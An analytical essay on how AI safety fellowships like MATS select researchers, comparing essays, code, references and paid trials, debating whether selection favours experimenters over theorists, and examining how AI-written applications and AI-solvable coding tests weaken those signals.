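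In a later article, Sackett and colleagues conclude from the new ranking that methods designed around a particular job tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits such as intelligence or personality. On that principle, neither code nor writing is inherently better evidence, because an essay and a replication are samples of different jobs. CodeSignal tests general programming under time pressure, which is not much like either job. The five-hour engineering exercise is much closer to experimental research.

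Sackett and colleagues note that work samples and knowledge tests don't suit entry-level jobs in which people learn the skills after being hired. Alignment fellowships are partly like that. The review also didn't cover portfolios of public writing, and most of the jobs in it were nothing like research.

Studies of research degrees are more closely related to this question, and their results are more discouraging. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) followed 280 students who started biomedical PhDs at the University of North Carolina. It compared students who published at least three first-author papers with those who published fewer. The groups did not differ in undergraduate grades, months of research experience, interview scores or scores on the GRE, a standardised test for graduate applicants. Their scores on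 the GRE's writing section, which consists of two timed essays, did not differ either.

Only the referees' ratings differed. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), the most productive students averaged 1.60, and students who had contributed to papers but never as first author averaged 1.93. The gap between the most productive students and those with no papers was smaller and could have been due to chance. The result fits with AI safety employers saying they trust people who have worked with a candidate, though these referees knew their students from laboratories, where a supervisor can watch someone do experiments for months.

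MATS has weaker evidence about references. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged a rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the others. Once MATS accounted for its reviewers' scores, knowing where the referee worked did not improve the prediction. But this analysis recorded only who the referees were, and the North Carolina study suggests that what they say is more informative.

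Larger studies have also found that admissions measures predict little. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,659 graduates of American programmes that train doctors to do research. Grades, test scores and time spent between degrees did not predict who would have a research career. In a smaller group from two universities, the admissions committees' overall scores did not help predict who would drop out. *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) found that the GRE did not usefully predict which students at Vanderbilt University would finish their PhDs or publish more papers as first author.

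All three studies covered only people who had been admitted. Those who were weak on one measure may have got in because they were strong on another, which could have hidden some useful predictors. The North Carolina programme made offers to fewer than a fifth of its applicants. The positive result for referees is easier to trust, because a correlation found among admitted people was probably stronger among all applicants.

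Selectors can also lose information when they combine the evidence. In Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students correlated 0.19 with their later ratings by teaching staff. Scores from a simple formula using GRE results, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous university correlated 0.38. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled many such comparisons in employment and education and found that experts who combined the evidence in their heads consistently predicted less well than a fixed rule.

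A vivid essay in a forum portfolio can affect how a selector judges the rest of an application. A selector who has just enjoyed an applicant's post on deceptive AI may forgive an untidy repository. An engineer with the same repository and no post would not get that benefit, even if the selector did not intend to give essays much weight.

### Fairer ways to compare candidates

The evidence suggests giving each candidate a sample of the job. A conceptual applicant might get a day to find the weakest step in a published threat model and try to repair it. An engineer might get an unfamiliar codebase and an experiment that fails for no obvious reason. Both could then explain their work in a page or two, so the engineer would still have to communicate and the theorist could not rely on an essay polished over several months. People who do both kinds of work could choose either task. Selectors should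 pay candidates for long exercises, because unpaid ones favour people with free time.

A selector who accepts essays as earlier work can accept repositories and experiment write-ups on equal terms. Code that belongs to a former employer is harder to deal with, but a structured interview can help if the interviewer asks every engineer about the hardest fault they have diagnosed, what they suspected first and which evidence changed their mind. Sackett and colleagues regard questions about past behaviour as a less direct way of sampling someone's work. A candidate could invent a story, but an experienced engineer asking detailed follow-up questions would have a good chance of noticing.

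Selectors should also score each piece of evidence separately and decide the weights before they see any applications. The weights can differ by role. An employer hiring someone to run training infrastructure might give public essays no weight, while a theory group might count them heavily. Fixed weights would at least make any preference for essayists visible, so others could dispute it.

Short trials come closest to the direct experience that employers trust. In Neel Nanda's 2025 selection process for MATS, applicants spent about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and wrote up what they had learned. Around 32 then joined a paid five-week online phase that ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chose about eight for the main programme, largely on the results of the sprint. The process gave people without a reputation a chance to earn one. Five of the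 eight fellows in an earlier round had had almost no experience of interpretability, and five former software engineers had got in over four rounds.

Trials are also biased against people with full-time jobs. An engineer with a full-time job can't easily take two weeks off, let alone the four weeks that some employers have proposed. Nanda acknowledged that busy people might struggle to take part. Part-time trials would help, as would waiving the trial if a colleague whose judgement the employer trusts has already seen the candidate work.

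Structured evaluations from mentors could show other employers how candidates did in a trial, so that candidates don't have to prove themselves again each time. Because of the halo effect, a form with separate boxes for research taste, speed and communication may not be enough. A mentor could instead describe one occasion when the fellow chose a good experiment and one when they fixed a difficult technical problem, and leave a box empty if nothing came to mind. MATS Research also reports a suggestion that fellows should work on large shared codebases and submit pull requests, as they would at an AI company. Engineers would then have a record of their own contributions, as theorists already do from posting on a forum.

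No one knows how well any of these methods predicts performance in alignment research, but a programme could measure this with little effort. For one cohort, it could ask every applicant for both an essay and an engineering exercise, have independent reviewers score the essays, and withhold those scores from the people choosing the fellows. Selection would then narrow the range of essay scores much less. If the true correlation between essay scores and later performance were 0.40, about 50 fellows would usually be enough to detect it.

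## Has selection tilted too far towards experimental skill?

Some long-time observers of the field think it now has the opposite problem. In their view, training programmes choose fast experimenters who barely understand why advanced AI might be dangerous, and they advance their careers by working on whatever is easiest.

### The argument about MATS

This complaint came up in late 2025 in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by Ryan Kidd of MATS arguing that the field gives founders too little status compared with researchers and prolific writers. Kidd mentioned that MATS had raised its bar with every cohort for four years. This astonished Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team and thought the median participant had obviously become worse. Habryka said that by the end of a programme, half of them "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all".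 They might be better at machine learning, but Habryka considered them worse contributors to the field than the early participants.

Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who finished their applications). The share of prospective mentors it accepted had also fallen from 100% to 27%. Kidd said that fellows' programming scores, their mentors' ratings and the jobs they later got had all improved, but had no charts available to show this. Kidd rejected the claim about half the fellows and thought Habryka was instead noticing a shift among mentors from theory to experiments. Kidd thought the average fellow probably spent far more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than three years earlier, and that this was good.

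Habryka and Kidd agreed on more than their tone suggested. Habryka guessed that ratings had risen because MATS had taken on more mentors who mainly wanted machine-learning skill and had found people who had it. Kidd said this was basically right, but added that most of the technical mentors Habryka admired also seemed to look for research ability and expected fellows to pick up strategy and research taste on the job. Habryka accepted that people can often learn these on the job, but was pessimistic about recruiting people who don't already care deeply about the risk.

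Much of this disagreement is about what a fellowship is for. If MATS exists to supply staff to existing teams, it should choose people who can run those teams' experiments, and employers say they need such people. Habryka worries that demand from large organisations pushes programmes towards training such staff rather than people who could lead. Asking the same employers again can't show whether that worry is justified.

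Richard Ngo, a MATS mentor who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, cared less than Habryka about whether technical researchers worry about catastrophe, and more about whether they want to understand deeply how intelligence works. Ngo thought a large majority of the projects at the latest MATS poster session looked shallow, though this impression came from a quick look and three months is a short time for deep work.

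Ngo partly blamed incentives, because even if a mentor wants a fellow to think carefully, the fellow's career will benefit most from a project whose merits others can easily see. Ngo's own 2017 internship was spent thinking and produced only some blog posts. Ngo believes it encouraged deeper thinking afterwards, but finds it hard to say how much of that was due to the internship. Another commenter, who had no PhD or programming skills, looked for MATS mentors who would let someone simply think, write and be challenged, and found very few.

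### Why researchers might choose easy problems

John Wentworth had offered a broader explanation in December 2024, in a post-mortem of the alignment field. He accused most researchers of "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a street lamp because that's where the light is.

In Wentworth's main example, Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows. She comes to understand why it is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge their answers. He gets some small, tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that he has produced something, even though nobody can easily measure whether it has made humanity safer.

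An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 researchers work on a hard problem, where each grant has a 5% chance of leading to a presentable result, and 50 work on an easy one, where the chance is 60%. Funders have no preference for easy problems. They renew every grant that leads to a result and no others. After one round, about 2.5 people remain on the hard problem and 30 on the easy one, so 92% of the remaining researchers are doing easy work. After two rounds, the share is 99%.

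Wentworth also thinks that newcomers notice the central difficulty, see no way to start on it, and retreat to something manageable, then find a reason why that was the right choice. In Wentworth's account, AI companies add to the pressure because a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly will adopt whichever theory of safety seems most compatible with doing so. Wentworth proposed recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, with or without the degree, and giving them a community mostly separate from the existing field.

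None of this proves that the field has chosen badly. Wentworth acknowledged that the same selection would occur if the easy problems were the right ones, but assumed that they mostly weren't. Wentworth also wasn't criticising experimental work as such. Wentworth said that theorists were not the only people who made headway on the hard problems, and later told a commenter that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

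### The replies to Wentworth

One commenter compared the position of Wentworth's critics with the early history of large language models. Many academics had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that made no progress on real understanding, and had largely ignored papers that later proved important. The commenter suggested that unglamorous work on today's models might likewise be the start of a real solution. Wentworth agreed that most work in any field is poor, but objected that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular.

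Another reply is more troublesome for anyone choosing researchers, because theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones. Paul Christiano, for example, once published 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many theorists must therefore be wrong, and a wrong theorist who refuses to be distracted may spend years on an irrelevant problem. The commenter guessed that this stubbornness had historically harmed alignment about as much as streetlighting. A selector who favours people devoted to "the hard part" has to judge which theorists have identified it correctly.

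Critics also questioned the story of Alice. One argued that theoretical objections to her problem apply to worst cases and don't rule out a patchwork of partial solutions, so she may have stopped at the first apparent obstacle. Others thought that theory tends to become unrealistic when it isn't regularly checked against experiments. A defender of theory answered that machine-learning researchers also make unrealistic assumptions, such as networks of unlimited size.

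Wentworth's account of recruitment was the easiest part of the argument to check, and it fitted MATS badly. Wentworth blamed university clubs for drawing in ordinary science undergraduates. But according to a reply citing MATS's figures, only about 20% of fellows over roughly four programmes were undergraduates, and about half of those accepted were working professionals. Personal recommendations were the largest source of applicants in the latest round, followed by posts on X, an introductory course, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. Student groups brought in fewer applicants than any of these. MATS may still encourage streetlighting, but not mainly because it recruits undergraduates.

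### Have the fellows become worse?

Habryka's claim about knowledge would be fairly easy to test. Simon Lermen, who took part in the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts, suggested asking applicants basic questions, such as why a system trained by rewards might come to seek power, without access to the internet or an AI model. One critic replied that applicants could easily prepare for such questions. Preparation would be a serious problem for an entrance exam, but much less of one for an anonymous survey at the end of a programme, when nobody has anything to gain by cheating. If MATS ran the same survey every year, the results could show whether half the fellows really can't explain the risk.

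The evidence so far is impressionistic. Lermen met people in the eighth cohort who seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but Lermen believed most participants were very concerned about it. In a poll Lermen ran, a significant minority appeared to have pre-ordered Yudkowsky's book on the subject. That suggests some of them were enthusiastic, but those who didn't order the book may still understand the argument.

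Even if participants' knowledge really has fallen, a change in how MATS selects may not be the cause. The first cohorts could draw on people who had been interested in AI safety for years and had been waiting for something like MATS. Once those people had taken part, later cohorts had to include more newcomers.

Kidd's acceptance rates don't settle the question either. Suppose the mix of applicants had stayed the same and MATS had ranked them all on a single score. Accepting the top 4.3% instead of the top 33% would raise the average fellow's score from about 1.1 to 2.1 standard deviations above the applicant mean. But if the score had a correlation of 0.2 with later performance, the average fellow's performance would rise by only 0.2 standard deviations. The applicants have also changed. Habryka pointed out that the acceptance rate would fall if MATS had become prestigious enough to attract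 people who are mainly good at getting into prestigious programmes.

Higher programming scores are weak evidence too, because they poorly predicted ratings among the fellows MATS admitted. The ratings can also rise without anyone improving. Suppose theory mentors give an average rating of 7 out of 10, experimental mentors give 8, and neither group changes its standards. If the share of fellows with experimental mentors grows from 50% to 80%, the overall average rises from 7.5 to 7.8.

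Habryka asked whether Kidd had ratings from the same mentors over time, which would remove that effect. Those ratings would not help if the mentors' own priorities had changed. A mentor who cared about strategy in 2022 and fast experiments in 2025 could give higher ratings to fellows they would have rejected in 2022.

A better comparison would have one panel score the work of several cohorts on the same scale, without knowing when each piece was written. The panel would include people who share Habryka's concerns and people who share Kidd's. Later fellows would still benefit from better AI tools and a larger literature, so the panel should also look at what each cohort's members had achieved two or three years after leaving. Kidd suggested a long-term comparison of outcomes across several training programmes, which would help show whether any decline was specific to MATS.

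MATS's career data show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a job that advances AI capabilities, which is some reassurance about their motivation. But critics may not accept these categories. Habryka argued in 2022 that the main result of the previous five years of empirical alignment research had been more capable AI, and someone who believes that would not be reassured by an alumnus joining a company's safety team.

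Teaching people about the risk doesn't guarantee a better outcome either. One commenter helped at workshops that MIRI used for recruitment between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect on any participant was that someone who had seemed uninterested in AI safety left an unrelated job to work on capabilities at OpenAI.

### Averages, exceptional people and Connectors

The quality of the average fellow may be the wrong thing to measure. Another commenter suspected, on what they estimated was about 80% armchair reasoning, that the early participants were slightly worse on average but more varied, and so included more of the people who went on to matter most. This fits Lermen's recollection that the fourth cohort had a few people more impressive than almost anyone in the eighth, but also more who were very incompetent.

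Cohort size also matters. In an invented example, the quality of early fellows has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3, the quality of later fellows has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, and anyone above 3 is exceptional. About 1 in 95 early fellows would be exceptional, compared with 1 in 290 later ones. Yet a later cohort of 100 would produce slightly more exceptional people on average than an early cohort of 30. Habryka could therefore be right that remarkable people make up a smaller share of later cohorts, even if Kidd is right that MATS finds at least as many of them. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd expects growth to increase the field's total impact even if it lowers the average quality of researchers.

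Kidd makes a similar argument about Connectors, MATS's conceptual thinkers. Their share of each cohort seems to have fallen, but Kidd thinks their number has generally grown because the programme has. MATS has published no count that would confirm this. A commenter's rough tally suggests a decline in one branch of theory, the study of what it means for something to be an agent, from about six mentors in an early cohort to two in a recent, larger one. The commenter wasn't certain which early cohort it was, and mentors in other areas may have taken on Connectors.

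If the number of theorists has grown, their falling share matters less for the supply of ideas, since ten good theorists among 100 fellows can presumably produce more ideas than six among 30. The share matters more for what fellows learn from each other. A theorist surrounded by people running experiments may find few colleagues who can criticise a proof, and may feel unproductive after a month without a result. This is partly why Wentworth wanted a separate community.

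Newcomers may also arrive too quickly to absorb what earlier researchers know. A commenter on Kidd's post compared this to "Eternal September", the name for a flood of new users that overwhelmed the customs of early internet forums. If that is the problem, admitting a few more Connectors won't solve it. MATS tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but they attracted less interest than its seminars, perhaps because fellows were competing for funding to extend their projects.

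### Would forum writing correct the tilt?

There is a good case for wanting experimenters to understand more than their own experiment. During the winter 2023–24 programme, when interpretability was dominant, one commenter worried that strong engineers were being sent into that area without the skills to judge whether it was useful, and so deferred to a few senior researchers. Another commenter argued that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field mostly needs people to execute them. But executing a bad idea well is still a waste, so someone has to be able to recognise when an idea is bad.

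Forum writing could be evidence of that understanding. An applicant who has written a careful post on why a safety plan might fail can probably explain why AI could be dangerous, an ability Habryka found missing. Lermen wanted a new measure "like LessWrong karma" but harder to game. Karma itself would be a poor choice, because applicants who knew it counted would start writing for votes.

Posts are less useful for finding the people Ngo and Wentworth want. One commenter on Wentworth's post thought that foundational work requires a willingness to stay confused for years, as Darwin and Einstein did. Someone doing that may have little to post. Rewarding a long list of finished essays could replace the pressure to publish experiments with pressure to publish opinions. Another commenter replied that a forum at least lets people share half-formed thoughts, and a third noted that Einstein sent more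 than 14,500 letters, but didn't say how many were about physics. Selectors looking for such people would learn more from unfinished notes and long exchanges in the comments than from polished posts.

Wentworth's ideal recruit might have no portfolio. A doctoral student in physics wrote in the comments that they had followed LessWrong for years, believed AI would probably kill everyone and would happily work as an underpaid assistant to a theorist. They had no concrete ideas for AI research yet and expected to develop some only by working with somebody. Their only lead was MATS, which they feared would push them into streetlighting. Giving more weight to forum essays would not have made a selector more likely to find this person.

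Selectors also risk choosing people for agreeing with the forum. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, wrote in a LessWrong comment that most of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover would be empirical. Among researchers who shared Cotra's picture of the problem, Cotra tended to be more excited about those running experiments. The comment's agreement score, which LessWrong keeps separate from karma, fell to −16 after about three people had voted. One of them had added a strong disagreement when the score was already about −7, expecting others to vote it up again. The score mostly reflected the opinions of two people whose votes carried a lot of weight, so a selector who took it as a measure of Cotra's judgement would have been badly misled.

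Some people would select for agreement openly. One commenter suggested that funders who trust MIRI should forecast how much MIRI will like a piece of research in five years, and pay for whatever scores above average. This would reward lasting value over immediate popularity, but only by MIRI's standards. A theorist who thought MIRI had misunderstood the problem would do badly even if the theorist was right.

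Selectors can test understanding without requiring agreement. They could ask applicants for the best argument that AI threatens humanity and the best objection to it, and mark both answers for accuracy and depth. A well-informed sceptic should do well, and so should a worried engineer who has never posted on a forum. Written answers still favour fluent writers, so a conversation where applicants can correct misunderstandings would be fairer to people who think more clearly than they write.

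Selectors have more reason to also require concern about the risk when they will have less control over people's later work. One participant in the discussion of Lermen's suggestions argued that an early-career programme can't control what its alumni do, so it should choose people whose own motives will keep them working on safety. Another replied that curiosity and pride in good work can motivate someone to build useful tools. The first answered that building more powerful AI would satisfy those motives just as well. This is a good argument for a general fellowship to require concern about the risk, but it is weaker for an employer who hires an engineer to maintain a particular safety tool, because the employer decides what the engineer works on.

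### Openings for theorists

Ngo has tried to change the incentives directly by choosing fellows who seem happy to think for the whole programme without feeling much pressure to produce visible results. MATS's *Richard Ngo* describes a stream on "coalitional agency", the study of how smaller agents combine into a larger one and how the larger one then changes their values. The work is abstract and philosophical, and mainly suits people with a strong mathematical background who have read some of Ngo's writing on the topic and find it interesting. The main selection criterion is clarity of reasoning. Ngo plans to spend about two days a week with the fellows in person, which shows a mentor much more about how somebody thinks than an essay does.

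That criterion could help a good forum writer, but it doesn't require a portfolio. Asking for people who already like the mentor's ideas also selects for shared views. This is reasonable in a small group that has to work on one theory together, but would be much less reasonable if every theory mentor thought alike.

The largest new source of theory jobs described so far, Resolution's $160 million grant, is mainly for experienced researchers. Beginners need something closer to what the physics student wanted, which was time, a modest income and someone to argue with. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thought about $30,000 a year would let such a person start thinking about alignment from scratch, whereas MATS would surround them with people who were applying for grants and choosing among fashionable projects. A defender of MATS disagreed about the value of mentors and colleagues, but agreed that fellows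 shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early in their careers. The defender wanted some fellows to have one or two years of funding without a deadline every six months, and reported working on a way to provide it.

Such grants would be hard to award. As another commenter pointed out, if foundational work can't be recognised as good for years, funders can't easily tell whom to support or persuade others to contribute. They could make many small grants and accept that most will lead nowhere, or rely on a few experts who have talked with the applicants at length. Kidd also thinks mentors might again value strategic understanding more as AI takes over some of the experimenters' work.

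## What are essays and code worth as evidence now that AI produces both?

Kidd's expectation about experimenters is a forecast, but AI has already changed what selectors can learn from an application. An essay used to show effort as well as skill, because a good one took time. Galdin and Silbert (2025) call this a costly signal of quality in *Making Talk Cheap*, which studies how language models disrupt it on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. A model can now write a competent essay in minutes, and often a working program too.

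### AI-written answers at MATS

For summer 2026, MATS ran applicants' answers through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 (37%) of the 2,104 applicants who wrote enough to analyse, according to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*

The share depended on the kind of writing. Pangram flagged 7% of first writing samples and 12% of second ones, but 33% and 38% of the answers to two questions for empirical applicants, and about half of the answers to two questions on technical governance. Applicants may have chosen samples they had already written with care, then hurried through the rest of the form. If so, that counts in favour of forum portfolios, which people also write for another purpose.

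MATS also asked applicants to explain how they had ranked the risks from AI. Streams ranked 5.1% of the 430 people whose explanation Pangram flagged as AI-written, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanation it classified as human-written. Reviewers may have marked people down for using AI, or the AI-written answers may have been worse, and MATS can't tell which. Weaker applicants may also have been more likely to use AI, since the flagged group had a slightly lower average composite score (1.47 versus 1.69). Among empirical applicants who reached the final stage, Pangram's scores barely predicted who would be ranked, with an AUC of 0.55.

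### What a detector can show

Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that it was the only detector they tested that could keep such mistakes to 0.5% of human texts without losing accuracy. MATS had about 5,000 answers analysed, and Pangram flagged roughly 1,400. Even if people had written all 5,000, an error rate of 0.5% would produce only about 25 false flags. False flags therefore can't explain most of the 37%, unless Pangram does much worse on application answers than on the texts in the study. MATS does warn that Pangram may wrongly flag people who use AI to correct their English.

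Detectors miss more AI-written text when someone tries to evade them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave models samples of an author's work and had them imitate the style. The June 2026 version of the detector Pangram missed about 10% of the imitations. Anyone with a few old blog posts could try this.

Even a perfect detector of AI writing would only show who chose the words. An applicant who took an argument from a model and rewrote it from scratch would pass. One who had an original idea but asked a model to turn rough notes into paragraphs would fail, even though a selector looking for conceptual ability would want that applicant.

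AI-written essays could make selection much less effective in the earlier invented example, where essay scores mostly reflected conceptual ability. Suppose 37% of applicants submit AI-written essays whose scores are unrelated to the applicants' ability but average one standard deviation higher than those of human-written essays. If the selector takes the top 10%, about 78% of the recruits will have used AI. The recruits' average conceptual ability will be only 0.39 standard deviations above the applicant mean, compared with 1.40 if nobody had used AI.

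Suppose a detector removes nine in ten of the AI-written essays and the selector fills the same number of places from the rest. The average recovers to about 1.08, although the selector also rejects some able people. These assumptions are pessimistic, because a good theorist can presumably get a better essay out of a model than a poor theorist can.

### A recruitment experiment in Ghana

The most informative experiment on how screeners treat AI-written essays comes from a charity that recruits graduates to teach in poor rural schools in Ghana. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) studied 697 people who applied to the charity in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became available. Each applicant answered six essay questions. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified at least one answer as AI-written for 60% of applicants, and the whole application as AI-written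 for 32%.

Human screeners and GPT-4 both graded every application against the same criteria. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose whether the grade that counted would come from a human screener alone, GPT-4 alone, or a screener who could revise their first grade after seeing GPT-4's. Applicants whose grade was high enough could attend an assessment day with a problem-solving exercise, a group activity, a practice lesson and an interview. Different assessors, who did not know how anyone's essays had been graded, scored them that day, and those scores determined who got an offer.

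| Whose grade counted | Applicants | Passed the essay stage | Got an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human screener | 194 | 59% | 21% |
| Human screener shown GPT-4's grade | 328 | 66% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 175 | 93% | 39% |

GPT-4 did better partly because it graded leniently and so turned away fewer good candidates. But its 50 highest-graded applicants were also more likely to get offers than the human screeners' top 50, so leniency wasn't the whole reason. People evidently found the essays hard to judge, since two screeners grading the same answer agreed only 44% of the time.

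Screeners graded AI-written essay answers about 10% higher than other answers, and GPT-4 graded them about 13% higher. At first the screeners favoured these answers as much as GPT-4 did, but they became more sceptical as they read more applications, although the criteria included no penalty for AI use. They were also more likely to overrule GPT-4's grade when an answer was AI-written.

This scepticism doesn't seem to have helped. When human screeners decided alone, 20% of applicants with fully AI-written applications got offers, compared with 21% of everyone else. When GPT-4 decided, the figures were about 43% and 37%, so applicants who let AI write everything did at least as well as the others once they got a fair chance at the assessment day.

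The experiment is a reason not to treat AI-written text as proof of laziness or lack of ability, especially in an applicant for an engineering job. It doesn't show that AI use never matters, because teaching a practice lesson has little to do with writing an essay, whereas a theorist's job is largely working out arguments and writing them down.

Good human writing may become more valuable to selectors who know how common AI writing is. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models valued high-quality letters written by people more. AI mainly improved the standard parts of weaker applicants' letters, and those parts had little influence on who got an interview. A forum essay has few standard parts, so AI editing might help the essay's author less, at least with a careful reader.

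### What the forums now allow

LessWrong tightened its rules on AI writing in March 2026. Authors must put any text that AI wrote or substantially edited into labelled blocks. The site automatically rejects posts that score too high on its AI detector, even those by established users, and is unlikely to approve a newcomer's post that is mostly labelled blocks. The moderators want readers to be able to treat a post as its author's testimony, so that an author who is asked why they are so confident of a claim won't have to admit that a model wrote the sentence and they don't really believe it.

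The rules exempt code, light editing, and arguments and examples that an author developed with AI's help but wrote up themselves. A recent LessWrong post is therefore reasonable evidence that the candidate chose the words and endorses them, but much weaker evidence that the candidate thought of the argument.

The line is also unclear in practice. Neel Nanda objected that the rules seemed to cover several of Nanda's own widely read posts, which began as dictation and then went through substantial AI editing. Moderators replied that those posts were fine and had scored zero on the detector. Nanda plainly understood the posts, so the outcome seems right, but it shows that a post can score low even when its author had a lot of help.

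The Effective Altruism Forum took a milder approach. Since July 2026 it has used Pangram to automatically label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, after finding that some authors falsely claimed to have edited AI text heavily. Its policy (EA Forum, 2026) describes posts that look worth reading but contain no ideas, or only a few bullet points' worth. A selector who skims portfolios could easily mistake such posts for good ones.

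### Code as evidence

The code that engineers offer as evidence has changed at least as much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers at both companies still direct or approve the work, so these figures don't measure how much of the thinking AI does.

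Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that AI agents started more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. This weakens Andy Jones's informal test for engineers, which was whether they could write a substantial pull request. An accepted pull request still shows that the maintainers wanted the change, but it no longer shows that the candidate could have written it.

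Replications have lost value in a similar way. Anthropic describes a benchmark, CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and almost always fifteen months later. Replicating a paper without its code is harder, but AI can now give a beginner a great deal of help.

AI may reduce one disadvantage engineers faced when selectors relied on posts. It can help engineers who dislike writing produce reports and help theorists run experiments, so more people in both groups should have work to show. But selectors will learn less from each piece about the person who submitted it.

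A finished repository is particularly poor evidence of how well a candidate checks code, because a reader can't tell which faults the candidate caught and which the model never made. Employers increasingly need people who can do this checking. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that coding agents made programmers more productive but created a bottleneck in code review. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of changes. Employers told MATS Research that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, whereas junior engineers often accept it and build something that others later have to rewrite.

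### Coding tests that AI can pass

Timed tests used to be the obvious alternative to portfolios. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, by Tristan Hume of Anthropic, describes one that Hume designed for engineers who make programs run faster on specialised chips. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and could use AI. More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024. It worked well, and several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees with little other evidence of their ability.

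Then Claude Opus 4 beat almost everyone within the time limit. Hume found the point where the model began to struggle, made that the new starting point and cut the limit to two hours. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score in two hours, so a candidate's best strategy would have been to give the model the whole task.

Hume didn't want to ban AI, because a ban would be hard to enforce and engineers use AI at work. Asking candidates to do much better than Claude alone also seemed unpromising, because they would spend half the time understanding the problem while Claude made fast progress. Hume tried another realistic problem, based on one of the harder ones from the job, but Claude solved it too. The version that worked uses puzzles in a tiny, deliberately strange programming language. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' previous work, but Hume was sad to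 lose the realism.

This makes it harder to follow the principle that a test should resemble the job. Models do best on familiar kinds of work because they have seen so many examples, so a designer who wants a test that models can't beat has to move away from what most engineers do. The puzzles may also stop working, because Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.5. Losing such tests would probably do the most harm to engineers like those undergraduates, who had no reputation and needed a test to prove themselves.

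Tests of judgement are also vulnerable to AI misuse when nobody watches the candidate. MATS classified 24 of the 393 people who took its research-taste test as having misused AI. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 averaged by applicants whose answers exceeded expectations. Streams ranked three of the 24, or 12%, compared with 47% of that top group. Mentors apparently ignored the high scores once they knew how people had got them. But they couldn't do that for anyone whose misuse went undetected, and the test's design didn't stop a model from doing well.

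### Will automation favour theorists?

The people MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 expected that within two to five years organisations would need fewer junior staff for technical work. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over the daily work of running experiments. If they are right, a forum portfolio that shows original thinking could soon matter more than it did in 2024.

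The first half of this forecast already looks plausible. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

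The second half is less certain, because AI is also getting better at the judgement that is supposed to remain. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The comparison favours the models, since Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly and another Claude model did the judging, so the improvement over five months is more meaningful than either figure.

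AI now produces original ideas too. In Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, the agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. If people only choose the problem, Connectors will have less to do than the interviewees seem to have expected.

However, the agents' success was easy to measure because the task had a clear floor and ceiling. Many arguments about advanced AI can't be scored that way. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that alignment work will be easier to automate when experiments or formal methods can show whether it succeeded. Researchers could then use that work to help automate conceptual research safely. One reader replied that the essay understates how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. If so, even empirical research may be hard to automate completely.

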